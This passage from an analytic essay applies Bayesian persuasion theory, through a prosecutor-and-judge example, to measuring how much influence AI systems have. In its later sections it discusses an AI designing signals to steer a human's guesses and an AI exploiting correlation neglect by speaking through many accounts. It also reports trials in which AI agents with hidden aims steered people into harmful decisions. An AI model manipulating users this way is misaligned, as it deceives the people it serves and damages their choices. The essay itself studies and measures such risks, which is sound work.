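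The investigation changes the kind of mistake the judge makes. Out of 100 defendants, she now convicts 30 innocent people instead of letting 30 guilty people go free. Her payoff treats these mistakes as equally bad, but the defendants presumably do not, and the theorem's guarantee covers only the receiver's payoff.

The guarantee that persuasion won't leave the receiver worse off holds only under certain conditions. The information must be free to her, and receiving it must not change the facts she is trying to learn. She must be deciding alone, since public information can leave a group of voters worse off. She must also update correctly, since receivers who depart from Bayes' rule can lose. However, *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (2026) proves that biased receivers never lose if their beliefs move only a fixed fraction of the way from the prior to the correct posterior.

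### Receivers who gain by being harder to persuade

The judge could benefit from the prosecutor's information if she could commit to a stricter standard than her own. Suppose she commits to convict only when the probability of guilt is at least T, where T is above 0.5. The prosecutor then gets convictions at a rate of 0.3/T. She still convicts all the guilty, so her only mistakes are convictions of innocent defendants, who make up 0.3/T − 0.3 of all defendants, and she is right with probability 1.3 − 0.3/T. At T = 0.75, she is right 90 percent of the time and his conviction rate falls to 40 percent, and at T = 1, he has to disclose everything.

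But she would want to break this promise. If the evidence put the probability of guilt at 0.6, she would rather convict. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) reaches the same conclusion about the receiver in its model, who would be willing to commit to a higher threshold if he could, because persuasion otherwise has no value to him.

Limiting how often the receiver can take an action may also make her better off. *On the benefits of being constrained when receiving signals* (Su, Kempe and Subramanian, 2021) studies a sender who prefers one action but, whichever action the receiver takes, would rather it matched the facts. The paper shows that with two states and under very mild conditions, a tighter limit on how often the receiver can take the sender's preferred action never leaves her worse off. For example, suppose the prosecutor slightly prefers just verdicts and a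 rule stops the judge from convicting more than 40 percent of defendants. He will want the guilty convicted first, so out of every 100 defendants she convicts 30 who are guilty and 10 who are innocent, and she is right 90 percent of the time. The paper also gives an example with more than two states in which the constraint hurts the receiver.

Limits on the sender can also help the judge. If the only available test fully reveals whether the defendant is guilty, the prosecutor will run it, because a 30 percent conviction rate is better than none, and the judge will always be right. Kamenica mentions work by Shota Ichihashi that finds the set of available signals that is best for a receiver with two actions. Kamenica also notes that a receiver can do better when the sender becomes less credible. This can happen when the sender compensates with a much more accurate official report, but it doesn't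 happen to the judge, who is right 70 percent of the time whatever the chance of tampering.

### A sender who wants only her mistakes

Suppose an enemy of the court takes over the prosecutor's job. He gets 1 for each unjust verdict and 0 for each just one. At belief μ, the judge picks the verdict more likely to be right, so she is wrong with probability

v̂(μ) = min(μ, 1 − μ)

This function rises from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0. It is concave, so the persuasion gain is zero at every prior, and the enemy can do no better than to say nothing. With the prior at 0.3, his persuasion value is 0.3, all of which comes from mistakes the receiver would have made without him.

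A sender whose payoff is the negative of the receiver's cannot gain from persuasion. To gain, he would have to give her information that made her choices worse, and a receiver who understands the signal would ignore such information. By contrast, an enemy who knows who is guilty and can issue verdicts in the court's name can make every verdict wrong.

If we measure a sender's power by how far he can push the receiver's payoff below what she would get without him, his power over a lone Bayesian receiver is always zero. This measure gives the prosecutor who wins a 60 percent conviction rate the same score as one whom the judge ignores.

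Another version takes full disclosure as the baseline. The judge would always be right if the prosecutor told her everything, and she is right 70 percent of the time under the investigation that is best for him, so he lowers her accuracy by 30 percentage points. The table compares the two baselines in an example where the prior probability of guilt is 0.3. Each sender knows, or can find out, who is guilty. In the last column, the sender discloses everything but otherwise behaves as before.

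| Sender | Persuasion gain | Just verdicts | Compared with no sender | Compared with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, wants convictions | 0.6 | 70% | 0 points | −30 points |
| Trusted, wants unjust verdicts | 0 | 70% | 0 points | −30 points |
| Trusted, wants just verdicts | 0.3 | 100% | +30 points | 0 points |
| Wants convictions, but the judge always acquits | 0 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
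| Forges a conviction for every defendant | 0 | 30% | −40 points | 0 points |

Compared with having no sender, only the forger does any harm, and the forger doesn't influence the judge's beliefs at all. A term for belief influence should count the senders who do influence the judge's beliefs and exclude the forger.

The full-disclosure baseline does better because it distinguishes the three prosecutors in the same way as the persuasion gain. When information is withheld, the judge can lose at most 30 points if she would have used it, and nothing if she always acquits or if someone else enters the verdict.

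But the judge loses the same 30 points whether the sender gets a 60 percent conviction rate or no convictions, so the loss is a poor measure of what he gets her to do. It is closer to a measure of how much she depends on him for information. Attributing the loss to him also assumes that he is the person who should have told her. A stranger who knows who is guilty but has never heard of the trial withholds just as much, and few people would say that he has power over the judge.

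The right baseline depends on what the receiver would have known otherwise, which might be somewhere between nothing and everything. Suppose a court replaces a witness who is right 80 percent of the time with the prosecutor's report. The judge is now right 70 percent of the time instead of 80, even though the report leaves her no worse off than having no information. The theorem covers information she receives on top of what she already has, so a perfectly rational receiver can end up worse off if a new adviser displaces an old source.

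Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that if persuasion systematically harms receivers in the real world, limited rationality may be the cause. Another possible explanation is that receivers have lost a source of information they used to have, and ruling this out would require knowing which sources they used before.

### How much an optimal sender leaves the receiver

The judge, who has only one verdict to reach, gains nothing from the prosecutor's best investigation. A receiver who makes several decisions may gain something, because a sender trying to influence one decision may have to reveal facts that bear on another. Yachbes and Tardos calculate how much the receiver can gain in their model of an AI system that wants a human to guess 1 for as many of n bits as possible.

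Let R₀ be the number of bits she expects to get right from the prior alone, and R the number she expects to get right when the AI uses a signal that is optimal for it. (If several signals are equally good for the AI, R refers to the best of them for her.) For each bit, add her point for a correct guess to the AI's point for a guess of 1. If the bit is 0, the two points always sum to 1, because a guess of 0 pays her and a guess of 1 pays the AI. If the bit is 1, they sum to 2 or 0. So if S is the number of guesses of 1 that the AI expects to get, and P the expected number of 1s in the string,

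R + S ≤ n + P

Beyond some point, then, any further success for the AI comes out of her score. The AI can always guarantee itself a certain S with the decoy string described earlier. Putting that guarantee into the inequality gives

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2

The right-hand side is halfway between her score from the prior and a perfect score, so an AI that optimises for its own goal closes at most half of the gap between them. Since she gets at least half of the bits right from the prior alone, R is also at most 3/2 times R₀.

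For ten bits that are each 1 with probability 0.3, R₀ is 7 and the formula limits R to 8.5. With the decoy, the AI gets at least 5.1 guesses of 1, so the inequality lowers the limit to 10 + 3 − 5.1 = 7.9. If the bits are also independent, the AI can get 6 guesses of 1, so she gets at most 10 + 3 − 6 = 7, which equals R₀. Yachbes and Tardos prove that she gains nothing whenever the bits are independent. In that case, the AI treats each bit as a separate trial and runs the prosecutor's investigation on every bit whose default guess is 0.

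If the bits are nearly independent, she gains very little. Suppose every string is at least 95 percent as likely as it would be if the bits were independent. In the ten-bit example, she can then get at most 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 more bits right than she would from the prior.

Strong correlations can help her more. Yachbes and Tardos construct a prior over six-bit strings in which only six of the 64 possible strings can occur. The third bit is 1 with probability 2/5 and each of the others with probability 1/2, so guessing from the prior alone, she gets 3.1 bits right on average. If the AI could treat each bit separately, it could get her to guess 1 for an average of 5.8 bits. The correlations limit this to 5, and under the AI's best signal she gets 3.9 bits right on average, about 1.26 times as many as from the prior alone.

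From one message in this signal, she learns that the string is either 100101 or 100110. Each of the last two bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so she is willing to guess 1 for both, as the AI wants. But she also learns the first four bits, including two 0s that the AI would prefer to hide. Pairing each of these strings with 111000 instead would hide those two 0s, but the signal already uses 111000 in other messages, and no signal can get the AI more than 5 guesses of 1 on average.

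Nobody knows the largest possible factor, but these results place it between 39/31 and 3/2. Yachbes and Tardos present their work as a contribution to alignment guarantees, but the 3/2 is an upper bound on how much she can benefit from the AI. The lower bound is R₀, which follows from the general theorem about free information, and the two bounds are equal when the bits are independent. Her only protection in the model is that a committed AI whose signal she understands won't make her guesses worse on average.

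Her score is also a poor measure of the AI's influence. With ten independent bits, she gets 7 right on average whether the AI stays silent or uses its best signal, but she never guesses 1 when it is silent and guesses 1 an average of six times when it signals.

### Changing beliefs and changing goals

So far the receiver has wanted the same thing throughout. Kamenica begins his survey with the premise that preferences, technology and information drive behaviour, which gives three ways to influence it:

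- Incentives change which action is worth taking, for example through payments, threats of violence or the supply of goods that go well with the desired action.
- Technology makes the desired action easier. Drivers who learn to open the car door with the hand farther from it have to turn around, so they notice approaching cyclists.
- Information changes what people believe about the results of their actions. Kamenica reserves the word persuasion for this route.

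The theory isolates the third route by assumption. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender cannot pay the receiver or otherwise change her payoffs, so her utility function u(a, ω) is the same before and after the message. Kamenica contrasts this with mechanism design, in which a designer takes people's information as given and chooses the rules of the game.

New beliefs can still reverse how the receiver ranks her actions. The judge prefers to acquit when she thinks the probability of guilt is 0.3, but if evidence raises it to 0.6, she prefers to convict. Her payoffs are the same as before, 1 for a just verdict and 0 for an unjust one. Only her estimate of which verdict is just has changed, although in everyday language we would say that her preference has changed.

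A speaker may also change the receiver's utility rather than her beliefs. According to *A model of non-informational preference change*, standard rational choice theory keeps an agent's fundamental preferences fixed and attributes every change in her preferences over options to learning. The paper proposes a model without this restriction. Each option has many features, and only some of them motivate the agent. If an experience or a psychological change alters which features motivate her, her preferences can change even though she has learned nothing. For example, a prosecutor might give a speech about the victims of released criminals that contains no evidence about the defendant. If the speech makes the judge care more about the harm of acquitting the guilty, she may convict on weaker evidence than before.

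To tell whether persuasion has changed a judge's beliefs about the defendant or her threshold for convicting, it is better to ask her about a hypothetical case than to look at one conviction. In a case where the probability of guilt is 0.45, she will still acquit if only her beliefs about the defendant have changed, but she will convict if her threshold has fallen to 0.4.

### A lower threshold for conviction

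In the persuasion model, a change in the judge's goals changes her threshold for convicting. If she considers letting a guilty person go 1.5 times as bad as convicting an innocent one, she convicts once her belief in guilt, μ, reaches 0.4. If she considers it 7/3 times as bad, she convicts at 0.3. A bribe could have the same effect. If the prosecutor pays the original judge a bonus worth 0.2 to her for every conviction, she convicts when μ + 0.2 is at least 1 − μ, so her threshold is again 0.4.

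The table continues the worked example with a prior of 0.3. Its last column counts correct verdicts using the original method, which treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad.

| Threshold | Default verdict | Persuasion value | Persuasion gain | Just verdicts under his best signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | acquit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.4 | acquit | 0.75 | 0.75 | 55% |
| 0.3 | convict | 1 | 0 | 30% |

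If a prosecutor persuades the judge to lower her threshold for conviction to 0.3, she convicts every defendant, which no investigation could have achieved at her original threshold. The persuasion gain excludes this effect because the formula takes her threshold as given and measures only what he can then achieve with information.

One could try to repair this by adding a separate score for influence over goals, but the effects of the two kinds of influence aren't additive. Suppose a prosecutor can run his best investigation and lower the judge's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. The investigation alone raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60 percent. The lower threshold alone does nothing, because she still acquits when the probability of guilt is 0.3. Together they raise the rate to 75 percent. The investigation adds all 75 points if he changes her goals first, but only 60 if he investigates first,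 with the change of goals adding the other 15. Dividing the credit between them therefore requires a convention.

A change in the judge's goals also removes the protection that free information gave her. At a threshold of 0.4, the prosecutor's best investigation leads her to convict all 30 guilty defendants and 45 innocent ones in every 100, so she is right 55 percent of the time. By her original standard, this is 15 points worse than acquitting everyone. By her new standard, the two outcomes are equally bad, because each of the 30 wrongful acquittals now counts 1.5 times as much as a wrongful conviction (30 × 1.5 = 45). The theorem still holds, but only for the utility she has when she decides. The prosecutor has harmed her only if the outcome is judged by her earlier goals, and the model gives no reason to prefer those to her later ones.

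The persuasion gain alone does not distinguish honest influence from manipulation, even when the receiver's goals stay fixed. Kamenica lists "manipulation of beliefs" among the keywords of his survey, although the sender in the basic model reports every result truthfully and the receiver knows how the sender obtained it. In the worked example, a prosecutor who wants just verdicts discloses everything and gains 0.3. A prosecutor who wants convictions, and values each one at 0.5, runs the test that incriminates 3/7 of the innocent and also gains 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The judge makes no mistakes with the first prosecutor, but convicts 30 innocent people per 100 defendants with the second.

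## Receivers who depart from Bayes' rule, and measured persuasion

The persuasion value limits what a sender can get from a receiver who shares his prior and updates by Bayes' rule. But *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) cites several studies in which judges made mistakes in statistical inference. One such mistake is base-rate neglect, which means giving too little weight to how common something was before the evidence came in. A prosecutor who knows that a judge does this can take it into account when designing his investigation.

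### Base-rate neglect

Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds. At a prior of 0.3, the odds of guilt are 0.3 to 0.7, or 3/7. A message multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the defendant is guilty divided by its probability if he is innocent. A widely used model by David Grether adds two exponents:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × (likelihood ratio)^β

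If both exponents are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If α is below 1, the judge neglects the base rate, and if β is below 1, she reacts too weakly to evidence.

Suppose β is 1. The prosecutor still wants every guilty defendant to produce the result g. If innocent defendants produce it with probability q, its likelihood ratio is 1/q, and the judge convicts as long as (3/7)^α/q is at least 1. The highest q he can use is therefore (3/7)^α, and his conviction rate is

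0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^α

This is 0.60, the persuasion value, at α = 1 and about 0.76 at α = 0.5. It approaches 1 as α approaches 0, because the judge then treats guilt and innocence as equally likely before she sees any evidence, and she is willing to convict even after an empty report.

Free information can also make the judge worse off, which it could not do when she followed Bayes' rule. At α = 0.5 she convicts 30 guilty defendants and about 46 innocent ones in every 100, so she is right 54 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent if she acquitted everyone. After a g signal she thinks guilt and innocence are equally likely, but only about 40 percent of the people she convicts are guilty.

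Other mistakes make the judge harder to persuade. If she gives the base rate its full weight but β is 0.5, the signal g has to be (7/3)², or about 5.4, times as likely for a guilty defendant as for an innocent one. The prosecutor's conviction rate falls to 43 percent, and the judge is right 87 percent of the time. So when updating is biased, the persuasion value can be too low or too high.

### Concavification with a distorted payoff

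Concavification still works under many of these biases. De Clippel and Zhang show that it works whenever the receiver's belief is a fixed function of the correct one. If the Bayesian posterior is ν, she believes D(ν), where the distortion function D may depend on the prior but not on the signal that led to ν.

An updating rule has this property exactly when two messages with the same relative likelihoods across the states always lead to the same belief. For example, a result that 80 percent of guilty defendants and 40 percent of innocent ones produce must lead the judge to the same belief as a result that 20 percent and 10 percent produce. The judge's belief must not depend on what the results are called or which other results could have occurred.

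The sender then plots the payoff he gets at each correct posterior ν when the receiver acts on D(ν), and concavifies the resulting function. For the judge with α = 0.5, D multiplies the correct odds by about 1.53, so she convicts once the correct probability of guilt reaches about 0.396. The usual formula gives 0.3/0.396, or 0.76 again. An unbiased judge with a threshold of 0.396 would give the same verdicts in this problem, so the verdicts cannot show whether the prosecutor is exploiting a bias or a harsher view of letting guilty people go.

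Grether's rule fits this framework, as do receivers who average the correct posterior with their prior and receivers who overweight small probabilities. The sender need not know the exact bias. If he considers several distortions possible, he can average his payoff over them before concavifying. If he knows only that the receiver's belief will be close to the correct one, he can plan for the worst case. A prosecutor who fears that the judge's belief may be off by up to 0.05 in either direction aims for a posterior of 0.55 and guarantees a conviction rate of 0.3/0.55, or about 55 percent.

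The baseline for the persuasion gain is one of two parts of the earlier theory that need revising. A Bayesian judge holds the same belief after an uninformative report as after no report. A judge who ignores the base rate entirely stays at a 0.3 probability of guilt and acquits if she hears no report, but an uninformative report moves her to 0.5 and she convicts. De Clippel and Zhang use no report as the baseline, which makes the prosecutor's gain 1. The gain would be zero if the baseline were an uninformative report.

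The other is the replacement of messages with recommended actions, which the inducible set relied on. If two messages each lead a Bayesian receiver to the same action, merging them into one message also leads her to that action. De Clippel and Zhang prove that, with three or more states, a one-to-one distortion preserves this property only if it maps straight lines to straight lines, which Grether's rule does not do when β differs from 1. In their example, β = 2 and the three states are equally likely. Two messages each lead the receiver to choose the first of two actions, but merging them makes her choose the second. The sender may therefore need more messages than there are actions, though never more than there are states.

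A sender does worst with a receiver who never updates and best with one who believes whatever the sender says. Between these extremes, de Clippel and Zhang find that no ranking of two updating rules with invertible distortions holds for every combination of goals and decisions. Bayes' rule makes a receiver neither the hardest nor the easiest to persuade.

### Several reports instead of one

A Bayesian judge reaches the same belief whether she hears two pieces of evidence together or one after the other. The timing can matter for a judge who departs from Bayes' rule, and in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Kobayashi (2026) lets the prosecutor exploit this by sending a series of reports. The judge updates after each report but gives her verdict only at the end.

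If she neglects the base rate, every update raises her odds to the power α, so her belief drifts towards 0.5 even when a report contains no information. With α = 0.5, the prosecutor can send an empty report first and then run an investigation in which innocent defendants produce g with probability (3/7)^0.25. He then wins convictions in 87 percent of cases. As he adds empty reports, his conviction rate approaches 100 percent from any prior below one half. Kobayashi remarks that such extreme results seem unnatural in some contexts, and that avoiding them may require limiting the number of steps or using a different updating rule.

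Kobayashi also identifies the biases for which timing does not matter. An updating rule is divisible if it gives the same belief whether the receiver processes several signals together or in sequence. Under some regularity conditions, a rule is divisible if and only if the sender's value is the same with one step as with two in every persuasion problem. Grether's rule is divisible when α = 1, whatever the value of β, and not otherwise. So a judge who only overreacts to evidence is no easier to persuade in stages than all at once. A judge who averages the correct posterior with her prior does not have a divisible rule, so some senders can gain by giving her their information in steps.

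Correlation neglect, in which the receiver treats related reports as independent, falls outside de Clippel and Zhang's class. The correct belief depends on how the sender has linked the reports, but the receiver's belief does not, so it is not a fixed function of the correct one. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, study a receiver who understands each report on its own but doesn't realise that one sender has coordinated them.

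The simplest way to exploit the judge is to repeat a test result. If she takes m copies of one result for m independent results, she raises its likelihood ratio to the power m. The prosecutor can then let innocent defendants produce g with probability (3/7)^(1/m). In a 2018 version of the paper, Levy and colleagues show that full correlation of this kind is optimal when utilities are binary. The table compares this repetition with empty reports to a judge who neglects the base rate. The first column gives the total number of reports the judge receives.

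| Reports | Base-rate neglect (α = 0.5), all but the last empty | Correlation neglect, identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

Sending copies of one signal works for a sender who always wants the same verdict, but a sender who wants the receiver to be wrong needs a more elaborate scheme. In an example from Levy and colleagues, states 0 and 1 are equally likely, and the sender wants the receiver to put the probability of state 1 at 2/3 or more when the state is 0, and at 1/3 or less when it is 1. With one signal he can fool her a third of the time. With copies he can never fool her more than half of the time, because a message that points to state 1 must occur more often in state 1 than in state 0.

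With ten signals, the sender can fool the receiver two thirds of the time, even though each signal alone is right with probability 0.6. When the state is 1, he makes all ten signals "1" a third of the time and exactly four of them "1" otherwise, so each signal is "1" with probability 1/3 + (2/3) × 0.4 = 0.6. But a receiver who sees four "1"s and believes the signals are independent concludes that the state is probably 0. The sender does the reverse when the state is 0. Anyone who knew how he had linked the signals would learn the true state every time, since four or ten "1"s can occur only in state 1, and zero or six only in state 0.

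Levy and colleagues prove that, as the number of signals grows, the sender can choose any belief for each state and make the receiver hold a belief arbitrarily close to it with probability approaching 1. Bayes plausibility then no longer constrains the sender. The enemy of the court, who could do no better than stay silent with a Bayesian judge, could make nearly every verdict wrong with a judge who neglects correlation. Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, since the sender has full commitment and many signals, and the receiver notices no correlation at all. But experiments find correlation neglect, and a single AI system that answers through many accounts or products would be well placed to supply reports that look independent.

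### Different priors

A receiver can also disagree with the sender while updating correctly. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Heterogeneous Priors*, Alonso and Câmara (2016) keep Bayes' rule but let the sender and receiver start with different priors that both know. The sender and receiver still agree on how likely each result is in each state.

If the prosecutor puts the probability of guilt at 0.3 and the judge's prior is 0.2, he can let at most a quarter of innocent defendants produce g, and he expects convictions in 47.5 percent of cases. If her prior is 0.4, he expects convictions in about 77 percent. Either way, her posterior is a fixed function of his, so the disagreement changes the value to him of each way of moving her beliefs but doesn't give him new ways to move them.

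Alonso and Câmara find that different priors are often enough to let a sender gain from persuasion where she otherwise would not. In their example, a politician wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project whose benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and his effort equals the benefit he expects. If they shared a prior, she could not gain, because persuasion cannot change his average expectation. But suppose she gives the three values probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, while he gives them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.50. He already expects a benefit of 1.7 and she expects only 1.1, so she expects that telling him the truth would lower his effort on average.

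She can still gain from a pilot test that reveals only whether the benefit is exactly 1.5. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5, and if not, it rises to about 1.83. She thinks the second result has a probability of 0.9, so she expects an average effort of 1.8. He thinks its probability is 0.6, so he expects 1.7, as before. Alonso and Câmara show that a sender can gain in this way at almost every pair of priors when there are at least three states, the receiver's action is his expectation, and the sender's payoff varies smoothly with that action and always responds to it.

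The persuasion gain now depends on whose probabilities go into the average. It is 0.1 under the politician's probabilities and zero under the bureaucrat's. An outside evaluator with a third set of probabilities would get another value.

### Ambiguous signals

So far the receiver has known how likely each message is in each state. A sender might do better by leaving these probabilities partly unspecified, if the receiver dislikes unknown odds. Cheng (2021), in *A Concavification Approach to Ambiguous Persuasion*, builds on a model by Beauchêne, Li and Li in which the receiver considers every posterior that the message could justify and picks the action, or random mix of actions, with the best worst case. The sender's value is again the concavification of a function, here one in which he chooses the set of posteriors she considers, and it can exceed the Bayesian value.

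Suppose the prosecutor runs his usual investigation but reports the defendants it clears under one code word, A or B, and a handful of guilty defendants under the other. The judge does not know which word is which. Either word could mean that the defendant is certainly innocent or certainly guilty, so either verdict could be certain to be wrong. Only a coin toss guarantees her an even chance of being right, so she tosses one and convicts half of the 40 percent of defendants whom the investigation cleared. This raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from 60 to almost 80 percent.

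By tossing coins, the judge is right only about half of the time. She could have foreseen this and decided to acquit everyone. Cheng, Klibanoff and colleagues (2024), in *Persuasion with Ambiguous Communication*, assume that she chooses the best response to every message before any arrives and then keeps to it. Under this assumption, ambiguity never helps a sender whose receiver has only two actions, so the prosecutor's conviction rate falls back to 60 percent. He gained the extra 20 points because she abandoned a plan she would have preferred at the start.

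With three actions, ambiguity can help the sender even against a receiver who keeps to her plan. In an example by Cheng and colleagues, a regulator designs a stress test for banks, and an investor chooses between two useful investments and a harmful speculation that pays her only when the banks are weak. Without ambiguity, the regulator does best by using a fully informative test with probability 3/4 and an empty one with probability 1/4. If the informative test were more likely, bad news would be convincing enough for the investor to speculate. But if she doesn't know the odds and dislikes the uncertainty, she acts as if the empty test were more likely than it is. Bad news then convinces her less, so the regulator can use the informative test more than 3/4 of the time. Both prefer the informative test, so this kind of ambiguity hardly looks like manipulation.

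### Offering interpretations

Lawyers in a real trial often argue about evidence that everyone has already seen. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) describes a persuader who proposes a model, meaning an account of how likely the evidence was in each state, but produces no evidence himself. The receiver adopts the model that best explains the evidence, given her prior, and uses it to update her beliefs. Persuaders face a trade-off because models that fit the evidence better move her beliefs less.

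We can calculate this trade-off for the judge. Suppose a witness saw the defendant near the scene. A model's fit is the overall probability it gives to that fact, which is 0.3 times its probability if he is guilty plus 0.7 times its probability if he is innocent. To raise her belief in his guilt to 0.5, the two parts must be equal, and since the first is at most 0.3, the fit is at most 0.6. To raise her belief to 0.9, the fit can be at most 1/3. The limit on fit is the prior divided by the belief the prosecutor wants, which is the same formula as for the conviction rate.

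Whether the prosecutor succeeds then depends on how well the judge's own account fits the sighting. If her account gives the sighting a probability of 0.5 whether or not the defendant is guilty, she adopts a story with a fit of 0.6 instead and convicts. If her account gives it a probability of 0.8, no story that would lead her to convict fits better. The true account has no special advantage, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that receivers often adopt a wrong model because it fits better. A receiver can therefore be most misled when the true model fits the data poorly, even if someone has told her about it.

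A persuader can also prepare for every outcome. *Tailored Stories*, by Aina, works out how far a sender can manipulate beliefs across all possible results by supplying models. Suppose a test gives result A or B, each half of the time, regardless of guilt. Beforehand, the prosecutor tells the judge that there are two schools of thought. According to the first, all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones produce A. According to the second, the same groups produce B. After an A, the first story has a fit of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for the truth and 0.4 for the second story, so the judge adopts the first story and convicts. After a B, she adopts the second and convicts again. She therefore always convicts, even though the test is uninformative and each story on its own satisfies Bayes plausibility.

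In their online appendix, Schwartzstein and Sunderam divide the effect of persuasion on the receiver's payoff into two parts. The information component is what she would gain by replacing her default model with the true one. The framing component is the further change when she uses the persuader's model instead of the true one. Since no model serves her better on average than the true one, the framing component is never positive. For the judge with the worthless test, the information component is zero and the framing component is a loss of 40 percentage points in accuracy, from 70 percent to 30. This division separates informing from misleading more cleanly than the persuasion gain does, but using it requires knowing the true model.

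### The persuasion rate

These models leave it to experiment to find out how people actually respond. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced a common scale for such evidence in a 2007 study of Fox News and voting, and DellaVigna and Gentzkow used it in 2010 to compare results from many fields. The persuasion rate is the share of people whom a message reaches and converts, out of those it reaches who would not have taken the action anyway:

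f = (y_T − y_C)/(e_T − e_C) × 1/(1 − y₀)

Here y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that take the action the sender wants, e_T and e_C are the shares exposed to the message, and y₀ is the share that would take the action if nobody received the message. Suppose a campaign sends leaflets to one group of voters and none to another. In the first group, 60 percent read the leaflets and 53 percent vote, compared with 50 percent who vote in the second group. The persuasion rate is (0.03/0.6) × (1/0.5), or 10 percent.

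The persuasion rate is 60 percent for the prosecutor's best investigation when every judge sees the result and none would convict by default. It would be 30 percent if he disclosed everything to the same judges. The rate is specific to one message strategy and one audience. It equals the persuasion gain divided by the share still open to persuasion only if the sender used his best signal.

The persuasion rate can also miss much influence, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. In the earlier case of judges whose thresholds for conviction are spread evenly between 0 and 1, full disclosure leaves the overall conviction rate at 30 percent, so the persuasion rate is zero. Yet 42 percent of verdicts change, because the 30 percent of judges who convicted everyone by default now acquit the innocent, and the rest now convict the guilty.

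### Language models as persuaders

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, set out to measure AI persuasion using the theory of Bayesian persuasion. They drew 475 cases from four collections of human arguments, including debates from debate.org and a Reddit forum where people ask others to change their minds. One language model, the sender, argued for a claim in either one message or three rounds of conversation. Another, the receiver, rated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The table shows the average movement towards the sender's side, in points. The last training row is for a small model trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and rewarded for moving the receiver.

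| Sender | Receiver | One message | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | 0.21 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, trained | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 |
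| Llama-3.2-3B, untrained | Mistral-7B | 1.21 | 1.34 |

The larger senders did better, and three rounds worked much better than one message. DeepSeek-R1's 1.27 points are about a fifth of the scale's range. All of these models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

The choice of receiver mattered at least as much as the choice of sender. With one message, an untrained 3-billion-parameter model moved Mistral-7B five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B, which is weak evidence that the small model is the more powerful persuader. Cheng and You concede that language models are not perfectly rational receivers. They had 45 people review 149 of the conversations, and report that the receiver generally updated in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. But the receiver in all of those conversations was Llama-3.1-8B, the least persuadable of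 the three.

Cheng and You define the theoretical benchmark as the persuasion gain, but their headline scores measure movement on the scale rather than the share of that optimum achieved, so they do not show how close any model came to it. The set-up also differs from the theory because, in training, the sender learns the state and then writes any message it likes, and the receiver never sees a rule linking messages to states. This is closer to cheap talk than to a committed signal. For many claims from a debate website, it is also hard to say what the true state would be.

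Cheng and You do compare the models' behaviour with the theory more loosely. Receivers with medium to high initial confidence in a claim shifted their beliefs the most, which roughly fits the prediction that persuasion benefits the sender most at intermediate priors. Larger models also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You take as a sign of adaptive disclosure. They measured this variation by how similar the messages were in meaning, which is a weak proxy for disclosure, since a model can change the subject without revealing anything about the state.

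### Trials with people

Human trials avoid the problem of artificial receivers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 304 participants in the United States. Participants judged factual claims and opinions on a slider from 0 to 100 percent, before and after reading an AI response. The responses varied in detail (little or much) and in how confident they sounded (low, medium or high).

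Detailed responses with medium confidence were associated with the largest overall changes in belief. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs but reversed fewer people's positions. This difference matters for measuring power because a shift in belief affects what someone does only if it crosses the point at which she would act differently. In a surprisingly large number of cases, the participant moved away from the AI's position, often because she had misread which side it was on, which no receiver in the standard model could do.

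Wu and colleagues also describe earlier trials that bear on whether persuasion can hurt people. Danry and colleagues found that misleading AI explanations were more persuasive than accurate ones, increasing belief in misinformation and weakening belief in accurate information. Sabour and colleagues found that participants whose AI agent had a hidden aim of steering them towards harmful options made significantly more detrimental decisions than those with a neutral agent. Whether the participants updated badly or updated sensibly on the false assumption that the AI was honest, the persuasion value would not have limited the damage.

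### Average shifts in belief and the persuasion value

Most persuasion trials report an average change in belief, but this average does not determine the sender's persuasion value. The prosecutor's best investigation raises the conviction rate by 60 points, although the average shift in the judge's belief is zero. If a stirring speech instead raised a naive judge's probability of guilt from 0.3 to 0.45 in every case, the average shift would be 15 points, but she would still acquit everyone.

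Bayes plausibility implies that the average shift in belief is zero if the receiver is Bayesian, shares the sender's prior and understands the signal. If a trial finds an average shift, the researchers may have chosen mostly true claims, so that good evidence moved people in one direction. The participants may also have started with priors that differed from the sender's, misjudged how the messages came about, or updated wrongly. A large average shift therefore partly measures how far the trial departed from the conditions under which the persuasion value applies.

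To estimate the value, researchers would need to know each participant's prior, the belief at which she would change her action, and how she updates, and they would need to search for the best signal. Wu and colleagues recorded beliefs before and after each response, which many trials don't do, but they compared six fixed styles of response instead of searching for the best one. Cheng and You used reinforcement learning to search for persuasive messages one case at a time, not for a rule that a receiver could know and still follow.

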